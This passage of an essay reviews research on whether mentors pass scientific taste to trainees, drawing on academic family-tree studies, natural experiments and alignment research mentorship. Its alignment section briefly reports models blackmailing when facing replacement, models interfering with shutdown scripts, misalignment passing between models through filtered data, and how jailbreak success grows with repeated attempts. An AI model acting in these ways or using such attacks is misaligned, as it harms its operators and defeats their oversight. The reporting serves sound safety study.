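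To work out how many trainees to expect by chance, the researchers used a computer to make 1,000 shuffled versions of the family tree. Every mathematician kept the same graduation date and number of trainees, but students who had graduated in the same year were randomly swapped between mentors. For example, a student who graduated in 1930 under a mentor with many trainees might swap places with one who graduated that year under a mentor with few. The shuffling breaks any link between a mentor's number of trainees and a student's, so a link that appears in the real tree but not in the shuffled ones is unlikely to be a coincidence.

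Among mentors who had ten or more trainees over their careers, the students they trained in the first third of their careers went on to have 29% more trainees than expected. Students from the last third had 31% fewer. Mentors with fewer than three trainees did best by this measure. Their students had 37% more trainees than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they trained. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific mentors may spend less time on each student as their careers go on, and that mentors with few students may give each one more. They also acknowledge that ambitious students may seek out rising mentors early.

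Hong, Liu and Ni (2026) examined the same question in recent American data in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*. They matched dissertations to lists of university faculty and then to publications, and a manual check found that 95.7% of the publication matches were correct. Their sample had 250,838 advisor-student pairs from 312 universities, with students who graduated between 2006 and 2019. They classed advisors as early-career if they were within ten years of their own doctorate for most of the student's training, and as late-career if they were more than twenty years past it.

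Students of early-career advisors published more, were cited more and had 27.5% higher odds of a faculty job in the United States than students of late-career advisors. Students of late-career advisors did slightly more disruptive work. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work instead of extending it. Hong and colleagues conclude that senior advisors "can transmit research taste", a term that rarely appears in this literature.

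The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The average difference in disruption was 0.006 on Hong and colleagues' adjusted scale. After graduation, senior advisors' students scored higher only among those whose work was already relatively disruptive. Among the least disruptive, early-career advisors' students scored higher. The average difference also lost statistical significance when Hong and colleagues accounted for how disruptive the advisor's own papers were. So the advisor's record seems to matter more than the advisor's age. Students may end up with a similar record because they absorbed the advisor's judgment or simply because they worked in the same area.

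Neither study gives much evidence that older mentors pass on more taste. Older mentors may still have better judgment but less time to share it. Ma and colleagues found that trainees were less successful if their mentor had many students or if they were among the mentor's later students, which also suggests that the limiting factor is the mentor's attention.

### Two mentors instead of one

Many scientists train twice, first as doctoral students and then as postdocs in another laboratory. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) asked whether trainees benefit from combining what their two mentors know. They studied 18,856 trios in the life sciences, mostly neuroscience, each made up of a trainee, a graduate mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. Some trainees had more than one graduate or postdoctoral mentor,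 so the trios cover 12,853 trainees.

Liénard and colleagues compared researchers by the wording of their abstracts. They counted the words in each abstract and gave more weight to those that were rare elsewhere, so that "cochlea" counted for more than "result". They then condensed the counts into 400 numbers and averaged these over all of a researcher's papers, which gave each researcher a direction in a space of 400 dimensions. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions. In a two-dimensional example, a graduate mentor who writes only about hearing would be at (1, 0) and a postdoctoral mentor who writes only about statistics at (0, 1), so their similarity would be 0. A trainee who writes equally about both would be at (1, 1), and her similarity to each mentor would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Liénard and colleagues left out papers that the two people had written together,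 because these would have made them look alike automatically.

Liénard and colleagues counted a trainee as having stayed in academic research if she later trained at least one person. About 60% did not stay. Compared with those who left, those who stayed had, on average, written papers more similar to those of each mentor, and their two mentors had been less similar to each other. They resembled the trainee at (1, 1), who connects two people with little in common. The researchers call this intellectual synthesis.

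The finding partly held up in a statistical model that considered several influences at once, although only 2,109 trios had enough data for it. Trainees were still more likely to stay if their mentors differed and if their own work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. Liénard and colleagues dropped similarity to the graduate mentor from the model because it did not improve the predictions. The number of people the mentors had trained mattered more than any text measure. The odds of staying rose by 8.9% for each additional trainee the postdoctoral mentor had per decade. The researchers also tested whether successful trainees had simply moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving subfield, and found no sign of it.

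Two dissimilar mentors could improve a trainee's taste by exposing her to two sets of standards, so that she notices which of her first mentor's convictions are only local custom. But they would also give her a rare combination of skills and two separate networks of potential employers. The data cannot distinguish between these benefits.

In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) found that difference between mentors can also be a risk. They studied 95,502 scientists in mathematics, physics and chemistry who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000. Each additional doctoral supervisor cut the odds of never training anyone by about 28%, and raised the expected number of trainees by about 29% among those in a position to have any. Skilled students may find it easier to get a second supervisor, though.

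For the 9,296 people with exactly two supervisors, Wuestman and colleagues measured how far apart the supervisors were on the family tree. Students whose supervisors had no known common ancestor had 13.5% higher odds of training nobody than students of the most closely related supervisors, but those who reached a position to train others had about 7% more trainees. In the life sciences, by contrast, trainees with dissimilar mentors were more likely to stay. One reason may be that two supervisors who disagree can disrupt a single doctoral project, while a postdoc works with her mentors one after the other. Another may be that distance on a family tree is a crude measure of how differently two people think. Liénard and colleagues tried a similar measure, and it did not help them predict who stayed.

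### A measurable research style

The studies so far ask whether trainees are as successful as their mentors. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, ask whether trainees work in a similar way, and measure how readily a scientist enters new fields. A simple count of fields would not show this, because people who publish more papers will usually touch on more fields. So they look at how fast the count grows, and find that it roughly follows the formula

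F ~ N^β

where F is the number of fields a scientist has entered, N is the number of papers she has published and β is a number that describes her style. A high β means that she keeps moving into new fields, and a low β means that she stays where she is.

Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. If two scientists with these values each began with one field on their first paper, the number of fields they had entered after N papers would be F = N^β. After 100 papers, the first would have entered 100^0.72 ≈ 28 fields and the second 100^0.23 ≈ 3. After 200 papers, the first would have entered about 45 and the second still only between three and four.

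Scientists with a high β published fewer papers a year but were more likely to produce highly disruptive ones throughout their careers. Lin and colleagues compared 87,840 scientists with their main advisors and found that those with a high β tended to have advisors with a high β. They show the size of this correlation only in a graph, but report that it falls by about 0.006 with each later trainee, so it would be roughly 0.05 lower for an advisor's tenth trainee than for the first. It also falls by about 0.001 for each additional year between the careers of advisor and trainee. Both declines are small, but they are what one would expect if people learn a style through close contact and busy senior advisors offer less of it.

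Lin and colleagues conclude that mentors reproduce their research style in their trainees. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to measuring how scientists habitually choose problems, rather than the rewards for choosing well. But some of the correlation could arise without any teaching. The share of scientists with a high β fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines they examined, so a trainee from the 1930s and her advisor would both tend to have a higher β than a pair from the 1990s, even if neither influenced the other. Typical β may also differ between disciplines, and students who like to move between topics may look for an advisor who does too.

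### Why trainees do best on other topics

Ma and colleagues found that trainees were more likely to win prizes or enter the National Academy the further their topics were from their mentor's and the fewer of their papers they had written with the mentor. If mentors passed on their best problems, we would see the opposite. Mentors may not expect this result. Ma and colleagues cite an older study in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named as their most successful trainees those whose careers were nearly identical to their own.

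In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined how far trainees should move from their mentors' research, using about half a million mentor-trainee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked any two of the pair's papers that a later paper had cited together, and counted each cluster of at least ten linked papers as a topic. They called a topic primary if it made up a larger share of the mentor's papers than the mentor's median topic did, secondary if the mentor had worked on it less, and new if only the trainee had published on it.

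The most cited fifth of trainees usually combined some of their mentor's topics with new ones. Trainees who eventually surpassed their mentors had their early impact mainly in the mentor's secondary topics, and over time more of their impact came from new topics. Very few trainees surpassed their mentor only in the mentor's primary topics. In chemistry, about 37% of trainees had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but less in the primary ones, while only 1% did the reverse.

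Xing and colleagues also measured the average distance between the trainee's papers and the mentor's, counted in links across the network. The trainee's citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. The same pattern appeared when they measured distance from the text of titles and abstracts. But they only tested this on scientists whose careers had lasted at least thirty years. That excludes people who left their mentor's topics early, failed and gave up research, so the curve does not show how risky independence is for a beginner.

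This seems to conflict with the finding that postdocs are more likely to stay in research if their work is close to their mentor's. But that study compared papers from the training years, while the studies of prizes and citations covered whole careers. A trainee may do well to keep her work close to her mentor's until she has a job, and then move away from it.

The pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that taste is a stock of good problems, or inside knowledge of which topics are about to become popular, because trainees would then benefit most from it on the mentor's main topics. The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that a trainee acquires taste by learning to agree with her mentor, which is what Olah's rating exercise trains most directly. Such a trainee would presumably choose the problems her mentor finds most attractive, and the mentor is probably working on those already.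 A thoughtful mentor might avoid this by judging problems for the trainee instead of for herself, as Polanyi's remark about finding a problem of the right difficulty implies. She would then send the trainee to a promising side topic that the mentor had no time to pursue.

The laureates' description of taste, as a standard of excellence and a sense for deep problems, fits better because a trainee can take a standard with her to another topic. She can also take habits, such as Checkhov's refusal to believe a morning's stable readings. Ma and colleagues favour this reading and describe what trainees gain as "rare and versatile skills". It does not by itself explain why citations fall again at large distances from the mentor's topics. Other causes could, since scientists who change topics abruptly tend to receive fewer citations for the new work and may lose the use of their mentor's contacts.

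Wick's account of taste as a learned model of what will prove fruitful explains the fall more directly. Someone who learned to predict this in one area should do so fairly well in a neighboring area and badly in a remote one. The account explains the other side of the curve less easily, because a trainee's predictions should be best on the mentor's own topics. Perhaps they are, but the mentor has already solved the problems the trainee would pick.

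If taste includes a style of moving between fields, as β suggests, it is not surprising that generalists' trainees do better outside their mentors' topics. A student who faithfully copied Herbert Simon would soon have left his topics, because Simon himself kept changing fields. But this cannot explain why specialists' trainees also do better outside their mentors' topics.

Finally, the pattern may have little to do with taste. When a trainee publishes on her mentor's main topic, other scientists may credit the mentor, just as Merton's laureates said scientists often credit eminent co-authors. Two trainees with equally good judgment would then receive different rewards, depending on how close their work stayed to a famous mentor's. The trainees who leave their mentor's topic may also have been independent thinkers before their training began.

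## Whether mentors cause their trainees' success

A successful mentor's trainees may do well because she attracted people who would have succeeded with anyone (selection). They may do well because she gave them money and equipment that other trainees lacked, or because her name and contacts made editors and hiring committees more sympathetic to them. Or they may have learned from her to judge problems and results better (transmission). Any of these would produce an academic family tree full of prizewinners, but only transmission would mean that taste passes from mentor to trainee.

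The surest way to test whether mentors cause their trainees' success would be to assign students to mentors by lottery. Few universities would agree to that, so economists have looked for events, such as a retirement, a death or a purge, that changed students' mentors for reasons unrelated to the students.

### How selection alone produces a gap

Suppose a department has twenty students. Nine are strong, and each of them has a 40% chance of a distinguished career no matter who supervises them. The other eleven each have a 5% chance. Two professors take ten students each, and neither teaches anyone anything. Professor Adler is famous, so most of the strong students apply to her, and she takes eight of them and two others. Professor Brandt gets one strong student and nine others. The number of distinguished careers to expect from each group is:

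Adler: 8 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.3

Brandt: 1 × 0.40 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.85

Adler's students succeed almost four times as often as Brandt's, although she has done nothing for them. A researcher could try to correct for this by comparing students with similar grades, but this works only to the extent that grades reflect ability. If Adler can spot a strong student in a half-hour conversation, much of the gap will remain. Matching mentors on their publication records, as Ma and colleagues did, has a similar weakness.

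The department can expect 3.3 + 0.85 = 4.15 distinguished careers, however the two professors divide the students. If Adler's teaching raises her students' chances by half, her group's figure rises to 4.95 and the department's to 5.8. So a researcher who wants to know whether Adler teaches anything should look at how the whole department's success changes when she arrives or leaves, rather than at her own students' success.

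### Economics students and their advisors

In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) made this kind of comparison for economics. They collected records of roughly 8,000 people who earned doctorates in economics and related subjects at Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. For the 5,676 who graduated between 1994 and 2017, they counted papers in 137 influential journals over the six years after graduation. The graduates averaged 1.56 papers, and about half had none.

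They measured three things about each student's advisors: how many papers the advisors had recently published in these journals, how many students they had recently advised, and how many papers those former students went on to publish. They first compared individual students, controlling for school and graduation year. The success of an advisor's former students was the best predictor of a new student's success. But ambitious students also look for advisors whose past students did well, so selection would produce the same result.

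They then grouped the graduates of each school into three-year blocks and asked whether a school's graduates published more, on average, in periods when its advisors were stronger. If the best students within a school merely end up with its best advisors, the school's average does not change. The table shows how many more papers a student published for each additional unit of the advisors' record. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

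| Advisors' record | Comparing students | Comparing school averages | Range for school averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more paper of their own | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| One more recent student | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| One more paper per former student | 0.29 | 0.12 | −0.25 to 0.49 |

The figure for former students' success fell by more than half and could easily be zero, as one would expect if much of it came from selection. But the range is wide enough to include the original 0.29 as well. Only the advisors' own research still clearly predicted success, so it is the most likely to be a cause. This is still uncertain, because the method removes sorting within a school but not between schools. A department that hires productive researchers may start to attract better applicants in the same years.

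Angrist and Diederichs also studied what happened when an advisor with exceptionally successful former students moved to another school. They found little evidence that graduates of the new school published more. But when the busiest advisors moved, students at the new school began to cite their work, and students at the old school cited it less. These advisors evidently had some influence on what students read and wrote about, though such influence doesn't necessarily make students more successful.

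A real benefit could still be hard to see in a school's average. These schools each produced about 25 economics graduates a year. If a newly arrived star advised three of them and each published half a paper more because of it, the average would rise by only 0.06 papers. The results therefore make it unlikely that a great advisor transforms a whole department, but they are consistent with her helping her own students a good deal.

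The busiest tenth of economics advisors accounted for about half of all advising relationships, and their students did not seem to do worse as a result. This complicates the idea that mentors' limited attention holds trainees back. Economics advisors may need less time per student than the mathematicians and scientists whose later trainees did worse, or busy advisors may attract students who need less help.

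### The mathematicians expelled from German universities

A much larger shock hit German mathematics in April 1933, when the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts because of it. They were 18% of the professors, but their work had earned 47% of the citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen professors, while fifteen of the 33 departments lost nobody.

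Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by how often other researchers had cited the papers that professor published from 1925 to 1932, then averaged the scores of the professors in each department each year. A department's score therefore changed only when people came or went. He then compared how students' success changed at departments the dismissals had damaged with how it changed elsewhere over the same years. Comparing each department with its own past removes lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen always having attracted better students than most places.

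Waldinger found large effects from a rise of one standard deviation in department quality, which is roughly the typical difference between a department and the average one. It raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of 11.

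Equipment can explain little of this, since mathematicians need hardly any. In Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger said he had ruled out the higher ratio of students to professors as the whole cause, and that the students of highly cited professors saw their careers suffer most. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so they could not easily keep supervising their students.

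Waldinger's later paper *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) compared the loss of people with the loss of buildings across the sciences. He estimated that losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that this drop persisted. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of its facilities cut output by a quarter as much, and the department recovered. In a summary for LSE, he cautioned that science now depends far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. His estimates also measure departments' output, not trainees' later careers.

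The mentor's name and contacts are harder to rule out as causes. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that established professors' productivity did not depend on the quality of their local colleagues, though it did depend on the quality of their co-authors. He suggests that local colleagues matter more to students because students do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, part of what the students lost in 1933 may have been introductions and letters of recommendation. A student of an exiled professor may also have had trouble getting a post in Nazi Germany, whatever he had learned.

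Selection may also have affected the results. German students at the time changed university about once on average, so some of the most able may have left the damaged departments after 1933. Waldinger controlled for the father's occupation in some comparisons, but this would capture only part of such a change. Because he scored whole departments, the benefit could have come from lectures, seminars and fellow students as well as from the supervisor.

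The German results look much stronger than the American ones, but they partly agree. In both, the measure with the best causal support is the professors' own research, not their record as teachers. The events also differed greatly in size. An American department that gains one star was already excellent, while Göttingen lost more than half of its professors in two years.

### When a physics advisor leaves Tokyo

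Neither of these studies proves that the individual mentor matters. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) comes closer, with a study of 1,484 physics students and their 119 advisors at the University of Tokyo. Students there join one professor's laboratory at the start of a two-year master's degree and usually stay through the doctorate. According to an account of Japanese physics training cited in the paper, they pick up "a taste for 'good' physics" along with practical skills. If the professor retires, dies or moves to another university, the students stay and someone else takes over.

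Kikuchi and Nakajima treat a student's gain in research output during each degree as the sum of the student's own ability, the advisor's quality and luck. They subtract the master's gain from the doctoral gain, which cancels out the student's ability because it is the same in both. They then compare students whose advisor left with slightly earlier students of the same advisor who had him for both degrees. Apart from luck, the remaining difference between the groups is the new advisor's quality minus the old one's.

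That difference is positive if the replacement is better and negative if he is worse, so over many departures it could average out to zero even if advisors mattered a great deal. Kikuchi and Nakajima therefore square it. If advisors are interchangeable, changing one for another adds nothing to the average square. If they differ, it adds

2σ²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of advisor quality and ρ is the correlation between the quality of the old advisor and that of the new one. Since ρ cannot be lower than −1, the added amount cannot exceed 4σ². Dividing it by four therefore gives the smallest value that σ² could have.

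The most cautious estimate of σ² was 0.0489, so σ was 0.221. This means that having an advisor one standard deviation better raised a student's output during the doctorate by at least 0.54 standard deviations. In a simpler count, having such an advisor added 0.64 first-author papers in top journals, compared with an average of 0.39 per student. Studies of undergraduate teaching that used students' grades found effects of about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly a tenth as large.

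Kikuchi and Nakajima checked several other explanations. The result held when they gave students no credit for papers written with their advisor, so it did not come just from advisors adding students' names to their own papers. It also held when they used only advisors' moves and deaths, which students could hardly have foreseen when they chose a laboratory. Losing an advisor did not change output on average, which counts against general disruption as the explanation.

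However, the evidence comes from relatively few students. About 14% changed advisors between degrees, and professors' departures caused about half of those changes, affecting little more than a hundred students. In the raw data, results varied only slightly more after a departure. The difference became considerable once Kikuchi and Nakajima matched the professors who left with similar professors who stayed. Changing advisors might also ruin one student's project and free another from a bad one, which would increase the variation even if all advisors were equally good.

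If the estimate is right, advisors in the same department differ greatly in how much they help their students. Equipment probably explains less of this difference than it would in a comparison between universities, because the new advisor was often the laboratory's second-in-command or worked in a closely related field. But an advisor's "quality" here covers everything the advisor brings, including grants and friends on editorial boards.

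### Learned access and lent access

*The chaperone effect in scientific publishing* (Sekara, Deville and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence about the role of a mentor's name. In the most prestigious journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*, scientists rarely appeared as senior author unless they had already published in the same journal, often as a junior author. The senior author is usually the head of the laboratory. This chaperone effect was stronger in medicine and biology than in the physical sciences.

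A junior author may learn from the first paper what the journal's editors consider important and how to present a result to them. That would be a kind of taste, though perhaps for what *Nature* publishes rather than for what is true or fruitful. Or editors may take the paper more seriously because they know the senior colleague's name. A laboratory that publishes in *Nature* can also choose its members, so it may select people who were already likely to succeed.

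Sekara and colleagues also found that in high-impact journals, papers by chaperoned senior authors had more impact on average than papers by newcomers. This is some evidence that the chaperoned authors had learned something. If editors merely accepted weaker papers from people they knew, we would expect those papers to have less impact than the newcomers'. But scientists also tend to cite names they know, so the higher citation counts could be another benefit of having had a famous colleague.

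Publishing together is a poor sign that one person has taught the other. In *The association between early career informal mentorship in academic collaborations and junior author performance*, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2020) counted a senior scientist as a junior scientist's mentor if the two had written a paper together at the same American institution, which gave them about three million pairs. They concluded that junior scientists with highly cited mentors went on to write more highly cited papers and, more controversially, that women with a larger share of female mentors wrote less cited papers.

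*Nature Communications* retracted the paper about a month after publishing it. Critics had objected to using co-authorship as a measure of mentorship, and three independent experts supported them. The three researchers who wrote the paper maintained that their findings about co-authorship itself were still valid, and that may be so. But co-authorship doesn't always involve mentorship, since a young biologist may analyse samples for a senior colleague's paper and never discuss with her which experiment to do next.

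Using co-authorship to identify mentors also misses real ones. Of the 5,676 economists that Angrist and Diederichs studied, only 193 had published a paper with an advisor by the end of their graduation year. The rest had advisors too, so a search for co-authors would have missed nearly all the advisors. Publishing with an advisor before graduation also did not predict how much a student published afterwards, once Angrist and Diederichs controlled for whether the student had published at all.

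### When a star scientist dies

Deaths offer another way to estimate what eminent scientists contribute to their collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. How much a collaborator's output fell depended more on whether he worked on similar ideas than on whether he had worked near the scientist or been socially close. This is more consistent with losing a source of ideas than with losing a nearby colleague's help.

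Many of these collaborators were established scientists, not trainees. Still, a simple account of transmission does not easily explain the persistent fall, since someone who had fully absorbed the star's judgment should have been able to manage without her. Perhaps the collaborators had kept asking her which idea to pursue and had acquired only part of her judgment themselves.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their active careers with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

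The researchers suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while she was alive. Her questions may have been good ones, but she and her circle also seem to have neglected questions that other scientists later found valuable. Taste that passes down a lineage can therefore preserve a mistake, especially if everyone who might correct it stays away.

### Success is not the same as taste

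The studies of events in Germany and Tokyo give fairly good reason to believe that a scientist's success depends partly on who trains him. But these studies, like those based on family trees, measure careers rather than judgment, and a mentor can help a trainee's career without changing how he thinks. She can correct his drafts and recommend him for a job. She can also choose his research problem, and then his early papers show her taste rather than his.

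This is a particular problem for the Tokyo study, which counted papers only up to the fourth year after the doctorate. Some of those papers probably began as the advisor's idea. Waldinger counted citations to papers from the first thirty years of a career, a period that continues long after a supervisor would have stopped choosing the topics. Those citations could reflect lasting good judgment or a good first job that gave the student time to write.

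To isolate taste, researchers would have to ask trainees which of several unfinished projects will turn out well, both before and after the trainees had spent years with mentors they had not chosen. Once the projects finished, the researchers would have to check whether the trainees had become better at predicting the results or only at predicting their mentors' opinions.

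## What alignment mentors teach

A beginner in ordinary machine learning can develop taste partly by watching what other researchers adopt. In *How to do research*, John Schulman tells beginners to notice which ideas others build on and which they ignore because they are too complicated, too fragile or too small an improvement. Much of what gets adopted depends on benchmarks, since people tend to use methods that raise the score. Alignment researchers rarely have such a signal, so their mentors must teach some judgments that ordinary machine learning does not directly reward.

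### Judgments beyond the benchmark

An alignment researcher has to decide which failure is worth studying, often before any system in public use has failed that way. Fellows in a training program at the AI company Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Without a benchmark to guide them, the fellows and their mentors had to decide that an AI acting against its employer deserved months of work over many other possible failures.

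Researchers then have to judge whether behavior that looks like misalignment is an artifact of the test. Some models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated by reading one model's written reasoning and varying its instructions. The model seemed to be trying to finish its tasks, and when they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. A model might still resist shutdown in other circumstances, but the original test had not distinguished a wish to survive from confusion about which instruction came first.

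A third judgment is how well a result from today's models will hold for stronger ones. Fellows at Anthropic had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student developed the same preference. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only if both models started from the same base model. A company therefore has more reason to worry when it trains a new model on the output of a closely related model than on a competitor's output.

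Sometimes a researcher can extrapolate with a formula. Ethan Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, gives an example from his work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues wanted to know how an attacker's success rate p grows with the number of attempts N. They saw no clear pattern until they plotted −log p against N with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points then fell roughly on a straight line, which means that

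−log p ≈ aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after 10 attempts and on 32% after 100. (These numbers are invented.) Then −log p has halved, which is the same as taking the square root of p. If the line stays straight, the attack will succeed on about 56% of requests after 1,000 attempts and 75% after 10,000. A team that can afford only a hundred attempts can therefore estimate what a more determined attacker would achieve. But this predicts the effect of more attempts on the same model. Researchers seldom have such a line for the change that worries them most, from today's models to much more capable ones.

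Finally, a researcher has to ask how a result would reduce risk if it were true. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of dangerous jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its higher-risk models. It is easy to see how that research could prevent harm. The connection is less direct for most alignment research, and a trainee may need a mentor to point out that no result of an experiment would change what anyone does.

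### What mentors tell trainees to do

Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs many examples. The trainee's own projects supply examples slowly, so he recommends getting more from a mentor. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the trainee should predict the mentor's answer and the reason for it. If she predicted A and the mentor says "neither", she knows what to ask about. She should then explain the mentor's reasoning in her own words until the mentor agrees she has it right. She can also practice on papers by stopping after the introduction to predict the methods and results.

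Nanda also suggests learning skills in order of how quickly feedback arrives. A newcomer to interpretability should spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that she should work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well. With two-week sprints, she decides whether to stop about 26 times a year, while Olah expects testing whole ideas to give only a few pieces of feedback a year. The sprints teach her less about choosing a research direction, a skill Nanda expects to take much longer to learn.

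Nanda warns that people usually feel sure of their ideas long before their intuitions are reliable. He thinks an exciting result is more likely than a dull one to be false, because few true results are exciting and a fair number of false ones are. His example is a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by steering the model's internal activity in a meaningful direction. Other researchers later found that a random direction worked just as well, because the change was so large that it broke the model. To catch such mistakes, Nanda tells trainees to remove each part of a method in turn and check whether the rest still works.

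Some exercises in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* do not rely on a mentor's opinion. Olah points out that a researcher who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries. When someone else publishes work on an idea she hasn't tried, she can compare the result with what she expected. He also suggests asking researchers how they pick problems, and reading about scientists who pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Another exercise is to list ways one's own research community has recently been wrong, and to state the strongest version of a rival school's view. Olah has met doctoral students who bend their interests to suit an advisor. He thinks their ideas become good compromises rather than good research, and that they miss a chance to develop taste.

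In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah distinguishes taste from technique, such as a chemist's skill with a pipette or a programmer's with a code editor, and says taste is probably harder to develop. Perez's advice concentrates on technique. When he judges how well a collaborator is doing, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving the project's direction, split evenly between daily decisions and the larger question of what to study. The remaining 10% covers communication and miscellaneous qualities. He gives execution even more weight for beginners, because he often sets the direction himself.

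These weights understate how much judgment he expects, because "getting ideas to work" includes choosing good next steps between meetings. Perez asks trainees to bring their results and a ranked list of what to do next to each weekly meeting. He and the other supervisors know less about the details than the trainee does, so they find it easier to rank proposals than to invent them. As the trainee improves, her list should become better than anything he would have suggested, until he mostly just approves it. This resembles the gradual withdrawal of support in cognitive apprenticeship. The trainee chooses an experiment every week and hears within minutes what an expert thinks of it, but she may get through a whole project without practicing how to choose a problem.

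Perez wants trainees to start with the easiest test of an idea, perhaps sending a chatbot 10 to 100 messages before training anything. Lawrence Chan, another machine learning researcher, gave similar advice in January 2023. He had met many newcomers who were building ambitious projects out of several ideas they had just read about, sometimes because a mentor had assigned the project. He advised them to first test whatever was most likely to make the project fail, using stand-ins for the difficult parts. For example, someone designing a debate between two AI models could start with two people.

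Quick tests can also mislead. One researcher replied to Chan that in deep learning, improvements on toy problems often fail to carry over to real ones, and Chan added this caution to his essay. Nearly two years later, he no longer actively recommended the essay, because alignment research had become much more experimental and other people had published the same advice. Much of that advice is now in course readings, such as the guides by Schulman, Nanda and Perez that MAIA, an alignment group at MIT, recommends for its course.

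### A diary of alignment research

Records of people trying to follow such advice are harder to find. Kwa kept one in late 2023, and it contains another false lead besides the Go program that always played in the corner. He was testing an algorithm that searches a neural network for a circuit, the set of connections that does a particular job. He started with a tiny artificial network whose known circuit had 11 connections, and the algorithm reported that two of them were enough.

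The algorithm's answer was correct, but Kwa suspected a bug and spent much of a week confused by such results, writing more and more tests. The algorithm tested whether a connection mattered by replacing its signal with the signal from a different input. One component of the network produced the same output for every valid input, so replacing its signal changed nothing, and the algorithm left it out. Kwa could have discovered this sooner by looking at the component's outputs.

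He also worried that an algorithm that did better on artificial networks might do worse on trained ones, and expected that finding out would be messy and slow. On other days he worked on risk. He drew diagrams linking research directions to their possible uses, and planned a rough table estimating how likely each direction was to succeed, whether it would apply to future kinds of AI, and how much good it would do if it did. Published papers rarely include this kind of reasoning, but a trainee choosing between two projects needs it.

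### Two training programs

Many newcomers now learn alignment research through short fellowships. One of the largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which operates in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was the program's largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants got one. In autumn 2026, MATS began running three cohorts a year instead of two.

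About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, its unsigned analysis of the selection process. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. In summer 2022, it accepted a third of applicants. It has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

A fellow can expect at least an hour a week with her mentor, or 10 to 12 hours over the main program. That is about one and a half working days, whereas the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks working with the Russians to learn one measurement. Many fellows get more time. Those at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, often meet their mentor for two or three hours a week and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. But a fellow who sees her mentor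 only in a weekly meeting may, like the apprentice butchers at the wrapping machine, never watch him work.

Anthropic's program has grown faster. Anthropic originally planned a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, but more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. They work for four months, with about $15,000 a month to spend on computing. Anthropic's announcement for new applicants does not include the number of mentors or applicants.

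### Who chooses the problem

In both programs, senior researchers propose many of the projects. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. The largest group at MATS begins with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at key milestones.

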